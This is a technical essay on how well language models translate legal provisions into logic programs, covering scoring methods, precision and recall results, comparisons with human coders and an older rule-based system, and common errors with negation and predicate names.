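Splitting the task into stages had let GPT-3 write programs for logic puzzles, but here the two-stage method did worse than the best single prompt. Swapping the second-stage model hardly changed the results, so the researchers infer that most of the errors came from the first stage. If the first model omits an atom or chooses a poor one, the second has to build its rules from a faulty set of atoms.

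### Six questions about each translation

Horner and colleagues scored the translations with six yes-or-no questions. The first applies to a snippet as a whole and the other five to each rule separately:

- **Q1, completeness:** do the rules together cover everything in the snippet?
- **Q2, syntax:** is the rule well formed?
- **Q3, meaning:** does the rule correspond to something in the text? A rule fails if it mentions facts that the law does not, joins conditions with "and" where the law has "or", or repeats another rule in different words.
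- **Q4, deontic label:** are the obligation, permission or prohibition and any negation correct?
- **Q5, premises:** does the rule have the right conditions, with none missing and none superfluous?
- **Q6, names:** are the names of the atoms meaningful and, where appropriate, reused?

A rule that fails one of the questions Q2 to Q5 automatically fails all the later ones. The success score S of a snippet is the average share of Q2 to Q6 that its rules pass, and a snippet that fails Q1 has its score cut in half. As a formula,

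S = m × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where n is the number of rules, pᵢ is the share of the five questions that rule i passes, and m is 1 for a complete translation and 0.5 for an incomplete one. The overall score is the average over all snippets. A stricter version, S*, gives a snippet 1 if its translation is perfect and 0 otherwise.

The clause on closing complaints makes a convenient example. A supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or if the supplier has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e). In one experiment a model produced these five rules, here with labels added:

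```
r1: consentConsumer(X)      =>  [P] closeComplaint(X)
r2: compliedWithClauseC(X)  =>  [P] closeComplaint(X)
r3: compliedWithClauseD(X)  =>  [P] closeComplaint(X)
r4: compliedWithClauseE(X)  =>  [P] closeComplaint(X)
r5: -consentConsumer(X), -compliedWithClauseC(X),
    -compliedWithClauseD(X), -compliedWithClauseE(X)
                            =>  [F] closeComplaint(X)
```

Rule r5 is the prohibition with superfluous premises mentioned earlier. Horner and colleagues also object that the name `compliedWithClauseC` does not make clear which clause C it refers to, and they would prefer `clause8.2.1cComplied`. If we apply these objections and find no other fault, the rules score as follows:

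| Rule | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| r2, r3, r4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.8 each |
| r5 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 0.6 |

The shares add up to 4.0, so the average over the five rules is 0.8. The translation covers the ban and its four exceptions, so it passes Q1 and m is 1. Its score S is therefore 0.8, while S* is 0.

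Without the halving, a model could raise its score by leaving out difficult rules. If the model had omitted r5, the other four rules would average 0.85, which is higher than before. But the translation would lack the ban on closing complaints, so it would fail Q1 and its score would be halved to 0.425.

S does not measure how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose r1 had been labelled [O] instead of [P], an error that did occur with an early version of the prompt. The supplier would then have a duty to close a complaint whenever the customer consents. Rule r1 would fail Q4 and everything after it, and S would fall from 0.8 to 0.68. S would fall further if r1 kept the right label but all five rules failed on their premises, even though a lawyer might consider the false duty worse than clumsy conditions that lead to the right result.

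### Agreement with the gold standard

The success score depends on the researchers' judgment of each rule. To compare their results with earlier work, Horner and colleagues also used precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's output that has a match in the gold standard, and recall is the share of the gold standard that has a match in the model's output. A model that writes very little can have high precision and low recall, and one that writes a lot can have the reverse.

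They measured both at three levels. The easiest is finding the right terms, which here means atoms. The next is writing a rule whose conclusion has the same meaning as the conclusion of a rule in the gold standard. The hardest is a full match, where the premises must also have the same meaning. The table gives precision first and recall second, in percent, for a selection of set-ups:

| Set-up | Terms | Matching conclusion | Full match |
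|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one snippet at a time | 62 / 84 | 77 / 85 | 63 / 69 |
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 73 / 81 | 89 / 81 | 68 / 62 |
| o4-mini, all snippets at once | 81 / 75 | 87 / 79 | 77 / 69 |
| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 84 / 78 | 83 / 58 | 81 / 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all snippets at once | 86 / 72 | 87 / 52 | 74 / 44 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (second setting) | 80 / 83 | 91 / 79 | 80 / 69 |
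| DeepSeek-R1 for atoms, GPT-4o for rules | 68 / 71 | 82 / 69 | 66 / 56 |
| Dragoni and colleagues, no language model | 83 / 91 | 80 / 92 | 59 / 67 |

For full matches, the best precision was 80.56% and the best recall was 69.23%. According to the detailed results, GPT-4o achieved the best precision with all the snippets in one prompt, although the paper's text attributes this result to a fine-tuned model. In that set-up, GPT-4o wrote only 36 rules, of which 29 matched, leaving 23 of the 52 gold-standard rules without a match. Three set-ups reached the best recall, including the fine-tuned GPT-4o, which had the best overall balance of precision and recall. Of its 45 rules, 36 matched fully. A lawyer who started from its draft would have nine rules to correct, discard or accept as additions, and would have to supply up to 16 that were missing or wrong.

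Many of the failures were in the premises. GPT-4o, working on one snippet at a time, wrote 42 rules with a matching conclusion, but only 32 of them also had matching premises. The models usually identified what the supplier had to do correctly, but were less reliable about when. The main problem with terms was that the models produced too many. The o3 model found 58 of the 69 atoms in the gold standard but wrote 93 in total, partly because it gave the same condition different names in different snippets.

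Small differences in the table mean little. Missing one rule in the gold standard lowers recall by almost two percentage points, and the models' output varied between runs even with a fixed random seed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The figures also describe models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *DeonticBench* (2026), a harder test, contains questions about statutes and policies, each with a reference program in Prolog, an older logic programming language. All eleven models tested did poorly on its hard parts, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

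### The older system without a language model

Dragoni and colleagues extracted rules from the same clauses with grammar software and hand-written patterns. Their system first joins each list item to the words that introduce the list, so that every sentence is complete. A parser then divides each sentence into chunks, and the system marks each chunk as an obligation, permission or prohibition using a list of expressions, such as "must" for obligations and "not be allowed" for prohibitions. Finally, the patterns turn the chunks into rules.

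One sentence in the code requires a supplier to acknowledge a complaint within two working days where the customer made it by email. The parser separates the acknowledgement from the condition about email, and treats the acknowledgement as an obligation because the introductory words contain "must". A pattern for the word "where" then makes the condition the premise and the acknowledgement the conclusion. Each part becomes a single atom, so "the complaint is made by email" is not divided further, whereas language models following their prompt would divide it.

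The system produced 41 rules, of which 33 had a matching conclusion and 24 matched fully. Its precision on full matches was 59%, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and the language models' recall was about the same as the system's. However, the two studies counted the gold standard differently, and Horner and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable. Dragoni and colleagues report 65 terms and 36 rules, while Horner and colleagues found 69 terms and 52 rules in the same clauses. The 24 fully matching rules are 67% of 36 but would be only 46% of 52, although a finer division of the rules might also have produced more matches.

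The older system's 91% recall for terms is also doubtful. Dragoni and colleagues report that it found 49 correct terms out of 65, which is 75%. If the lower figure is right, most of the language models found a larger share of the terms than the older system did.

The comparison also leaves out the stronger version of that system. Dragoni and colleagues added a second parser, which analyses the logical relations between words, and the number of full matches rose from 24 to 29 out of 36. They call the resulting 80.56% precision, but it is recall, because it is a share of the gold standard. The best precision of the language models is also 29 out of 36, but those 36 are rules that GPT-4o wrote. The second parser achieved its result by proposing 51 relationships as possible rules, 16 of which had no counterpart at all. There is therefore only weak evidence that language models translate more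 of the law than the older method, and somewhat better evidence that they write fewer wrong rules.

The practical case for language models depends more on the work they save than on these scores. A language model needs a prompt with three examples. With the older method, according to Horner and colleagues, a successful extraction took many rounds of adjustment and depended on the exact format of the input, so it saved little time over encoding by hand.

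### Obligation, permission and prohibition

In all the experiments that Horner and colleagues compared with the older system, the language models gave every atom the correct deontic label, including atoms with no counterpart in the gold standard. The first version of the older system gave the right label to 47 of its 49 correct terms, or 96%.

This is a good result, and mistakes here could be serious, but the task may have been easy. The older system, which relies on grammar software and a list of expressions, also scored 49 out of 49 on these clauses when it used the second parser. The code introduces its long lists with phrases such as "A Supplier must take the following actions", which settle the label for everything that follows. A statute that expresses duties less directly, such as with "is liable" or "is entitled", would be a harder test.

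A rule can also have the right label but the wrong premises, as r5 does in the translation of the clause on closing complaints. Horner and colleagues did not test whether models can rank conflicting rules, because they left out the superiority relation, which the clauses seldom needed.

### Correct rules that count as errors

Precision counts every rule without a match in the gold standard as an error. Each rule can have only one match, so a model scores lower if it divides a provision more finely than the analyst did. For the first item in clause 8.2.1(a), the gold standard has three rules, and the language models typically wrote six. At least three of the six must count as errors, even if together they have exactly the same meaning as the analyst's three.

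Dragoni and colleagues pointed out that the number of rules depends on the logic. If a duty arises under either of two conditions, one encoder may write two rules and another just one, with a single atom that covers both conditions. They suggested counting the provisions in the legal text instead, and by that measure their system covered 31 of 35.

A model can also lose points by noticing something that the analyst left out. Clause 8.2.1(b) covers customers who are dissatisfied with the time a complaint will take and customers who want their complaint treated as urgent. In both cases the supplier has to explain how it ranks complaints internally and how it escalates them. The gold standard has rules only for the dissatisfied customers. Some language models added the missing pair:

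```
complaint(X), consumerRequestsUrgent(X)
      => [O] informInternalPrioritisation(X)
complaint(X), consumerRequestsUrgent(X)
      => [O] informInternalEscalation(X)
```

Horner and colleagues consider these rules arguably justified by the text, but the rules lower the score as much as invented ones would. A model that wrote this pair and the two rules for dissatisfied customers would have 50% precision on the clause, even though all four rules were right. Better models could make this problem worse, since a model more thorough than the analyst will produce more rules that the gold standard lacks.

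The measures can also overstate accuracy, because they compare rules one at a time and do not test whether the rules work together. For example, the rule that permits closing a complaint after compliance with clause (c) could match the gold standard and still never apply, because the models did not use the same atom when they translated clause (c).

### Disagreement between human coders

Precision and recall measure accuracy only if the gold standard is right, but any encoding of a law is an interpretation of it. Most provisions never receive an authoritative interpretation because, as Horner and colleagues observe, only a court can give one, and it does so only for the provisions that a dispute depends on.

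One of the three examples in their prompt shows that a rule can reasonably be translated in more than one way. The code says that certain suppliers must not disclose personal information about a complaint "except as required to manage a Complaint with the TIO", the industry's ombudsman, or with the customer's consent. The sample answer treats the customer's consent as a permission to disclose and a request from the ombudsman as an obligation to disclose. The words "as required" support reading the latter as an obligation. But the sentence only states a ban and its exceptions, so another coder could reasonably treat both exceptions as permissions and look for the duty to cooperate with the ombudsman elsewhere in the law.

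Horner and colleagues cite an experiment that measured such disagreement. Three coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into DDL. In the first phase they worked entirely alone. In the second they agreed on a common set of terms and then wrote the rules separately. The figures show how far their encodings agreed:

| | Working alone | After agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
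| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

Much of the disagreement in the first phase came from vocabulary. An exception for "research or study" can become one atom or two, and if two coders choose differently, none of their rules that use it will be identical. A shared vocabulary removed many of these differences in the second phase, though that phase covered other sections of the act, which may have been easier. Even then, the coders agreed on the meaning of at most about half of their rules. The remaining differences were in how they read the law or divided it into rules.

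A full-match recall of 69% looks surprisingly high beside these figures, but the two experiments used different laws and different measures of agreement, so they don't show that the models encode law better than people do. The models' prompt also included solved examples in the style of encoding the researchers wanted, an advantage the coders lacked. The fine-tuned model had trained on a further 44 snippets from the same dataset as the gold standard, so part of its score may reflect how well it imitated one way of encoding the code.

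The experiment shows that a score near 100% is an unrealistic target. If two competent people disagree about half of their rules, a translation that perfectly matches one person's version will differ from the other's on about half. A gold standard written by one analyst can be used to compare how closely models match that analyst, but not to measure what share of a translation is legally wrong.

### An earlier test with a fixed vocabulary

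In *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models* (2024), Billi, Pisano and Sanchi used GPT-4o to write rules for Facilex, an existing program that advises lawyers on when one European Union country may refuse a request from another, such as a request to hand over a suspect. Facilex's rules are in Prolog, which has a form of default negation like that of ASP. The researchers gave the model some of the existing rules, the list of facts that the program accepts and the text of Article 4 of the law on the European Arrest Warrant, and asked it to write rules for the article without adding new facts.

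All the rules GPT-4o wrote ran, and the human expert had represented 23 of their 27 conditions (85%) in the same way. GPT-4o also added two redundant conditions, twice used a negative condition where the expert had used a positive one, and once wrote three rules where the expert had written a single rule with alternatives.

One of the extra conditions resembles the extra rules about urgent complaints. Under Article 4(6), a country may refuse to hand over a convicted person who is staying there, or is a national or resident, if it undertakes to carry out the sentence itself. GPT-4o included the undertaking as a condition, but the expert left it out because people who work in this field take it for granted. Billi and colleagues call the condition slightly redundant, although the article states it.

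The researchers then asked the model to check its own rules, and an engineer chose which problems it should fix. The model suggested that its condition about the undertaking was unclear, and in the revision it replaced the condition with a new predicate. This limited the undertaking to three placeholder offences, `offence1`, `offence2` and `offence3`, with a comment asking someone to fill in the real ones. Article 4(6) contains no such list, so the original condition was closer to the law than the revised one.

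The 85% is not comparable with the results for the telecommunications code because it counts conditions instead of whole rules and comes from one article. The fixed list of facts probably helped, since the model did not have to choose a vocabulary for them. Choosing a vocabulary caused most of the errors in the two-stage experiment and much of the disagreement between the human coders. GPT-4o was free to name the intermediate predicates that connect the facts to the final rule, and it chose different names from run to run.

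In a second task, GPT-4o turned court judgments into additional rules. One judgment explains when a person counts as "staying" in a country for the purposes of Article 4(6). The authorities have to make an overall assessment of several factors, including the length and nature of the person's presence and any family and economic connections. GPT-4o wrote this rule, shown here with shorter names:

```
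overall_assessment(P, S) :-
    presence(P, S, Length, Nature, Conditions),
    family_connections(P, S),
    economic_connections(P, S).
```

Billi and colleagues concluded that the model had represented all the key legal elements, and each factor does appear in the rule. But the rule requires all of the factors at once, whereas under the judgment a court weighs them against one another. A person with a long-standing job and no relatives in the country would fail the rule's test, even though a court could decide that the job was enough.

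## Encoding exceptions with the two kinds of negation

GPT-4o's rule about who counts as "staying" in a country included every factor in the judgment but combined them incorrectly. Similar mistakes are easy to make with exceptions. A translator has to decide which negation each exception needs and where to put it in the program. The English wording is little help, because "not", "without" and "unless" can each call for either default or strong negation. A program with a wrong choice usually runs normally and gives the right answer in many cases, so exposing the mistake requires finding a case on which the program fails.

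### Strong negation in place of default negation

Leaving court orders aside, the clinic must not release a record without the patient's consent. A translator might write

```
forbidden(X) :- patient(X), -consent(X).
```

Under this rule, the ban applies only if the program can prove that the patient has not consented. If Ann's file contains only `patient(ann)`, the program cannot derive `-consent(ann)`, so its answer set contains no ban. If the clinic then releases the record, the constraint `:- released(X), forbidden(X).` detects no violation. The fix is to write `not consent(X)`, or `not permitted(X)` once there are other exceptions.

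| Ann's file contains | Ban with `-consent(X)` | Ban with `not consent(X)` |
|---|---|---|
| a signed consent form | no | no |
| a signed refusal | yes | yes |
| neither | no | yes |

The two versions differ only in the last row. Someone who tests the program only on one patient who agreed and one who refused will miss the error, even though most patients who have not consented have probably not signed a refusal either.

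Ishay and Lee read "A if B unless C" as an instruction to assume that C is false unless it can be proved. This is default negation, and it is a sensible starting point for translating "unless" and "without" in a policy. However, the examples in a model's prompt may encourage strong negation instead. Beiser and Penz gave their model sample translations in which "Each wumpus is not metallic" becomes `-metallic(X) :- wumpus(X).` Strong negation is correct here because the sentence asserts that something is false. But a model that learned from such examples to replace every "not" with a minus sign would also write `-consent(X)` for a patient who has not consented.

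The short guide to ASP that Ishay and Lee put in their prompts would not correct this habit. It lists the minus sign only as an arithmetic operator, and its sample rules use `not` without explaining it. This may be another reason the guide did not improve the models' accuracy on default rules.

The form of DDL that Horner and colleagues use has only strong negation. In one solved example from their prompt, suppliers "not subject to the requirements of the Privacy Act" must keep information about complaints confidential. The example's answer includes the premise `-subjectPrivacyAct(X)`, so the duty arises only if the facts include a statement that the Act does not apply. This is defensible because a supplier should know which laws apply to it. Strong negation would be a mistake for a condition that people seldom record, such as the absence of consent.

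### Default negation in place of strong negation

Suppose the clinic adds a rule that it may destroy a record after ten years, once it has confirmed that no lawsuit about the patient's treatment is pending. A translator who treats every negative condition as a default would write

```
may_destroy(X) :- old_record(X), not lawsuit(X).
```

Ben's record is eleven years old, and nobody has checked with the courts. Since the program cannot derive `lawsuit(ben)`, it permits the clinic to destroy a record that a judge may need. This is the same mistake as crossing a railway line because one has not noticed a train. The rule requires proof that there is no lawsuit, so the repair uses strong negation, together with a rule about what counts as proof:

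```
may_destroy(X) :- old_record(X), -lawsuit(X).
-lawsuit(X)    :- searched(X), not lawsuit(X).
```

Under the second rule, the program concludes that there is no lawsuit if a completed search found none. Without such a rule, someone would have to enter `-lawsuit(ben)` by hand, because files rarely record the absence of a lawsuit.

That second rule makes a closed-world assumption about lawsuits, but only for patients whose names the clinic has searched. Under a closed-world assumption, whatever the program cannot derive is false, whereas under an open-world assumption it may be true or false. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025), a follow-up to the comparison of ASP and Pyke, used test problems of both kinds. ProntoQA makes the closed-world assumption, so every statement is true or false. ProofWriter makes the open-world assumption and adds "unknown" as a third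 possible answer.

A single assumption about missing information seldom fits a whole policy. The clinic can reasonably treat its collection of consent forms as complete, but it can't assume it knows about every pending lawsuit. The translator therefore has to choose the kind of negation separately for each predicate. Words such as "confirmed" or "established" are a sign that the rule requires proof. Even where default negation is right, the model extracting the facts has to read the file carefully, because the program will treat any consent form the model misses as nonexistent.

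### A missing general rule

Some provisions state a ban indirectly. The Australian telecommunications code's clause on closing complaints does so with the word "only". A translator who overlooks that word would write the four permissions, for consent and for compliance with clause (c), (d) or (e), but omit the prohibition.

Consider a customer who has not consented and a supplier that has complied with none of the clauses. No rule supports a ban, so DDL cannot prove one, and closing the complaint is weakly permitted. The four permissions make no practical difference, because they permit something that no rule forbids. The repair is to add the general rule, with each permission superior to it:

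```
complaint(X)  =>  [F] closeComplaint(X)
```

The same omission in the clinic's ASP program would leave `permitted(X) :- patient(X), consent(X).` with no rule for `forbidden`. Whether this causes harm depends on how people use the output. If Ann has not consented, a clerk who releases records only when the program derives `permitted` will correctly withhold hers, but software that blocks a release only when the program derives `forbidden` will release them. Writing the ban explicitly prevents the release in both cases.

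### Exceptions copied into the general rule

The model whose translation of this clause Horner and colleagues discuss did write the ban, but with the absence of all four exceptions among its premises, as in `-consentConsumer(X)`. The researchers call these conditions unnecessary. The conditions are also harmful, because strong negation makes each of them a fact that someone has to supply. The table compares this rule with the shorter one, `complaint(X) => [F] closeComplaint(X)`, assuming in both cases that the four permissions are present and superior to the ban:

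| Facts besides complaint(X) | With the copied exceptions | With the shorter rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | no conclusion | [F] closeComplaint |
| the customer refused consent | no conclusion | [F] closeComplaint |
| all four exceptions stated to be false | [F] closeComplaint | [F] closeComplaint |
| the customer consented | [P] closeComplaint | [P] closeComplaint |

With the copied exceptions, the ban would never apply to a supplier that kept no records about a complaint. Even if the customer explicitly refused, the ban would apply only if the facts also stated that the supplier had failed to comply with each of the three clauses.

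The rule may have been written this way because the experiments left out the superiority relation, and copying the exceptions prevents the ban and a permission from applying at the same time. But lifting the ban does not require copying the exceptions. If the shorter rule and the consent rule both apply and neither is superior, they block each other, so the logic can prove neither the ban nor an explicit permission.

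Copying is less dangerous in ASP, where the translator can use default negation:

```
forbidden(X) :- patient(X), not consent(X), not court_order(X).
```

This version correctly applies the ban to a patient with an empty file, but it fails if a court ordered the release of Ann's record and later suspended the order. The suspended order does not justify release, yet the ban does not apply because the atom `court_order(ann)` is still among the facts. The rule for the duty to release doesn't apply either, so the program reaches no conclusion. The problem is that the copied condition includes the exception for court orders without the further exception for suspended ones. Writing `not permitted(X)` avoids this because a suspended order produces no permission.

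### "And" in place of "or"

Either consent or a valid court order is enough to lift the clinic's ban. A translator who puts both conditions in one rule requires them together:

```
permitted(X) :- patient(X), consent(X), court_order(X).
```

If Ann consents and no court is involved, this program keeps her record closed against her wishes. In the telecommunications code, the equivalent mistake would keep a complaint open after the customer had agreed to close it, unless the supplier had also complied with clauses (c), (d) and (e). Writing a separate rule for each alternative fixes the mistake, and Horner and colleagues instructed the model in their prompt to write several rules where the law contains "or".

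That instruction works for permissions but can go wrong for a ban whose exceptions appear in its own conditions. Suppose the policy forbids release "unless the patient consents or a court orders it", and the translator splits the "or" into two rules:

```
forbidden(X) :- patient(X), not consent(X).
forbidden(X) :- patient(X), not court_order(X).
```

If Ann consents but there is no court order, the second rule still derives a ban, and the ban disappears only if both exceptions hold. The negation of "A or B" is "not A and not B", so the two negated conditions belong in one rule, separated by a comma.

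The word "and" can cause the opposite error. A policy might exempt "patients who consent and patients whose records a court has requested". Patients in either group are exempt, but a word-for-word translation would require a patient to be in both.

### The two negations in the wrong order

Beiser and Penz looked at why the solver rejected some of their model's programs, and concluded that strong negation seemed to be hard for it. Their example comes from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the following line in a puzzle about invented creatures:

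```
-not(spicy(X)) :- vumpus(X).
```

The model's rule was probably meant to express that vumpuses are not spicy, which in ASP is `-spicy(X) :- vumpus(X).` The minus sign must come directly before an atom, and `not` can come before the minus sign. So `not -spicy(X)` is a legal condition, but `-not(spicy(X))` is a syntax error.

Unlike the other errors, this one cannot pass unnoticed, since the solver refuses to run the program. The danger lies in the correction. If a model wrote the condition `-not(consent(X))` in the clinic's ban, it could remove the syntax error in three ways, each with a different meaning:

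| Corrected condition | The ban applies if the file contains |
|---|---|
| `not consent(X)` | a refusal, or nothing about consent |
| `-consent(X)` | a refusal |
| `not -consent(X)` | a consent form, or nothing about consent |

The solver accepts all three. The last would forbid the clinic from releasing the records of patients who agreed and lift the ban for those who refused. An error message about the position of a minus sign does not help the model choose among them.

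### How often these errors occur

The error involving `-not` and the ban with copied exceptions are known from individual examples. Horner and colleagues list using "and" for "or" among the faults that make a rule fail their question about meaning, but they do not report it separately. These studies also give no separate counts for strong negation used in place of default negation, the reverse error, or the missing general rule. They do report totals that include such errors, which give a rough idea of the scale.

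The `-not` example comes from the set-up in which Beiser and Penz added explanatory comments to the sample program. In that set-up, clingo rejected 3% of the ProntoQA programs (15 of 500) for all reasons combined, so the `-not` error can have affected at most 15. Across all their ASP set-ups and both sets of problems, the rejection rate ranged from 3% to 21%.

Programs that ran but gave a wrong answer were sometimes more common than rejected ones. With the same commented prompt, the solver rejected 59 of the 600 programs for ProofWriter, and another 122 ran but gave the wrong answer. Beiser and Penz do not break down these wrong answers by cause, so it is unclear how many involved negation.

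Beiser and colleagues tested seven models on the two sets of problems. Average accuracy with ASP ranged from 7% for Llama-8B, a small open model, to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 when it had enough room to reason. They report how many programs ran and how many of those were correct, but not which mistakes the models made.

Ishay and Lee provide a finer classification, though for puzzles. They sorted 610 faulty first drafts by models trained to reason at length:

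| Outcome of the faulty program | Number |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 |
| Wrong answer set | 117 |
| No answer set | 116 |
| Time limit exceeded | 17 |

In their separate count for the largest logic-grid puzzles, 44 of the 84 syntax errors made without a guide were faulty pooling and 40 were misused operators. Neither count has a category for negation. The missing constraints in the second count are the closest match to a missing general rule, but a puzzle's clues are explicit, whereas a ban may be implied by the word "only".

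Their default-rule problems are more informative about exceptions. The five models' first programs, written without a guide or any chance to revise, gave the right answer on 88.6% of the skeptical questions and 87.4% of the credulous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.5% and 96.0%, while DeepSeek V3 scored only 68.5% and 65.0%. So a strong model from 2025 could usually write a default correctly without help when the text made clear that it was a default. These scores may slightly overstate the quality of the programs, because a faulty program can still give the right answer by luck.

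For legal text, the best indication is the number of rules with the right conclusion but the wrong premises. Horner and colleagues compared four models in detail. When given one snippet at a time, each model wrote 39 to 44 rules whose conclusions matched the gold standard, but 8 to 11 of these had premises that did not match. That is about a quarter, but it includes every difference in the premises, such as a missing condition or an atom that the analyst had divided differently.

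A direct measurement would need cases in which the two negations give different answers, such as the patient with neither a consent form nor a refusal. NAF-Bench tests reasoning with default negation but excludes strong negation, so it does not provide this measurement.

### A separate predicate for exceptions

Programmers have a standard pattern that prevents most of these errors. The general rule contains a single negative condition, which means "and this is not an exceptional case", and separate rules define the exceptional cases. The usual name for the predicate is `ab`, short for "abnormal". It comes from circumscription, one of the classical approaches to defaults that Gao lists, in which a reasoner assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. The clinic's policy then looks like this:

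```
forbidden(X)  :- patient(X), not ab(ban,X).
ab(ban,X)     :- consent(X).
ab(ban,X)     :- obligatory(X).

obligatory(X) :- patient(X), court_order(X), not ab(order,X).
ab(order,X)   :- suspended(X).
```

If a court orders the release of Ann's record, the program derives `obligatory(ann)` and then `ab(ban,ann)`, which lifts the ban. If the court suspends the order, the program derives `ab(order,ann)`, so the obligation no longer holds and the ban applies again. The clinic's original program used `permitted` in much the same way. That works when every exception to a rule is a permission, but a suspension only cancels a duty, so it needs a separate predicate.

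Suppose the legislature now allows clinics to release records during an epidemic. The translator adds one line and leaves the ban as it is:

```
ab(ban,X) :- patient(X), epidemic.
```

This works because `not ab(ban,X)` is true only as long as no rule in the program derives `ab(ban,X)`. The new line adds another way to derive that atom, so it withdraws the ban in the new cases and changes nothing in the others. If the exceptions were written into the ban itself, someone would have to find the ban and edit it to add a new one. DDL likewise requires only a new rule and a new pair in the superiority relation for each new exception.

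The short ASP guide that Ishay and Lee used contains an instance of the pattern, although it does not point it out. In a planning example, a block stays where it was unless the plan moves it. With simpler names, the rules are

```
located(B,L,T) :- time(T), located(B,L,T-1), not moved(B,T).
moved(B,T)     :- move(B,L,T).
```

Here `moved` has the same role as `ab`. If the blocks could also fall, a second rule for `moved` would cover that case without changing the first line.

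The pattern gives each exception its own rule, so a translator has no reason to join alternatives with "and" or to copy them into the ban. The general rule always uses default negation. The choice between the two negations does not go away, but it moves into the rule for the exception, where a lawyer can find and change it. For suspended court orders, the options are

```
% the order stands unless a suspension is on file
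ab(order,X) :- suspended(X).

% the order stands only if the clinic has ruled out a suspension
ab(order,X) :- court_order(X), not -suspended(X).
```

A translator using this pattern can still leave out the general rule, but the omission is easier to detect. A simple text search can show that some rules derive `ab(ban,X)` and no rule uses it.

The first argument of `ab`, which names the rule, is essential. If the clinic's program used a single predicate `ab(X)` for both the ban and the court order, a patient's consent would also cancel the clinic's duty to obey the court. If a patient had a court order but had not consented, the obligation would make the case abnormal, which would cancel the obligation. The program would then have no answer set at all, like `p :- not p.`

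A model that translates a statute clause by clause can use the pattern to add an exception without access to the general rule's code, but it must use the same name for that rule as earlier clauses did. If it writes `ab(prohibition,X)` instead of `ab(ban,X)`, the program still runs, but the exception has no effect.

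## Keeping predicate names consistent across rules

A mismatch like the one between `ab(prohibition,X)` and `ab(ban,X)` can happen with any predicate. A solver treats a name as only a string, so `consent` and `patient_consented` are no more related than `consent` and `lawsuit`. A language model that translates a policy one clause at a time has to choose names anew for each clause, and it often chooses different names for the same concept.

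### What happens to an unmatched name

Suppose clause 1 of the clinic's policy forbids the release of a record without consent, and clause 7 explains that a signed form counts as consent. Translated separately, the clauses might become

```
% clause 1
forbidden(P) :- patient(P), not consent(P).

% clause 7
patient_consented(P) :- patient(P), signed_form(P).
```

Ann has signed the form, so the program derives `patient_consented(ann)`. But nothing in the program can derive `consent(ann)`, so `not consent(ann)` is true and the answer set also contains `forbidden(ann)`. Each rule would pass a lawyer's check against its own clause, but together the rules forbid releasing any record, whatever the patient has signed.

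The effect of an unmatched name depends on how it appears in the condition:

| Condition that nothing can supply | Its truth value | Result for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| `consent(P)` in a permission | never true | consent never permits a release |
| `not consent(P)` in a ban | always true | the ban covers every patient |
| `-consent(P)` in a ban | never true | the ban covers nobody |

Mismatched names also hide contradictions. A program that contains both `consent(ann)` and `-consent(ann)` has no answer set, which at least alerts someone to the problem, but `patient_consented(ann)` and `-consent(ann)` don't conflict. Similarly, in DDL, a rule for [F] release doesn't conflict with a rule for [P] disclose, because DDL treats them as different acts. If Ann consents, it proves both conclusions, even if one rule is declared superior to the other.

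### Four attempts to make models reuse atoms

Horner and colleagues found this problem throughout the telecommunications code. The gold standard has a single atom, `resolvable15Days(X)`, for complaints that the supplier can resolve within 15 days. Most models changed the name from one snippet to the next, using variants such as `resolveIn15Days(X)`, `resolvedBy15Days(X)` or `cannotResolveIn15Days(X)`. The only atom they reused regularly was `complaint(X)`, an expected atom named in the prompt. With one snippet per prompt, o4-mini produced 96 atoms, compared with 69 in the gold standard. Duplicates like these account for some of the extra atoms, though others may come from dividing conditions more finely.

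A model given only one snippet has no record of the names it used earlier. Horner and colleagues first tried including every previous snippet and its translation in the conversation, but the scores fell slightly. They suspect that the extra text distracted the models from the snippet being translated.

The researchers then replaced the history with a plain list of earlier atoms and an instruction to try to reuse them. This increased reuse, but the models often put the old atoms where they didn't belong, and the researchers abandoned the method without scoring it in full. An atom used for the wrong condition is harder to notice than a duplicate atom, because the rule looks consistent with the rest of the program.

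In the third attempt, the models received all the snippets in one prompt. The table shows how the output changed from one snippet at a time to all at once:

| Model | Atoms | Atoms matching the gold standard | Rules | Fully matching rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96 → 64 | 57 → 52 | 51 → 47 | 30 → 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 → 58 | 56 → 50 | 47 → 31 | 31 → 23 |
| GPT-4o | 77 → 64 | 56 → 54 | 47 → 36 | 32 → 29 |

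Most of the atoms that disappeared had no match in the gold standard. For o4-mini, the number without a match fell from 39 to 12. But a model can also shorten its list of atoms by leaving things out or writing coarser rules. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a third fewer rules and had eight fewer full matches. The exception was o4-mini, which wrote almost as many rules as before and got six more of them right, so seeing the whole text can help some models.

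The last attempt was the two-stage method. Its extraction prompt includes a rule against negation in names, which would rule out `cannotResolveIn15Days`, but no instruction to reuse names from other clauses. With DeepSeek-R1 as the extractor, the finished rules contained 72 or 73 atoms, depending on the second model. Only 49 matched the gold standard, fewer than any model had found in a single stage without fine-tuning. Horner and colleagues suggest giving the list of earlier atoms only to the extracting model, so that the model writing the rules could still correct a bad choice.

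### Clauses that refer to other clauses

Cross-references cause a similar failure. For the permission to close a complaint after complying with clause (c), (d) or (e), the models created sensible atoms, such as `clause8.2.1.c.complied(X)`, but never used them when translating those clauses. A supplier could therefore do everything clause (c) requires and still have no permission to close the complaint. Putting all the snippets in one prompt did not solve the problem. Horner and colleagues conclude that better prompts are not enough and propose a separate refinement step after the first draft.

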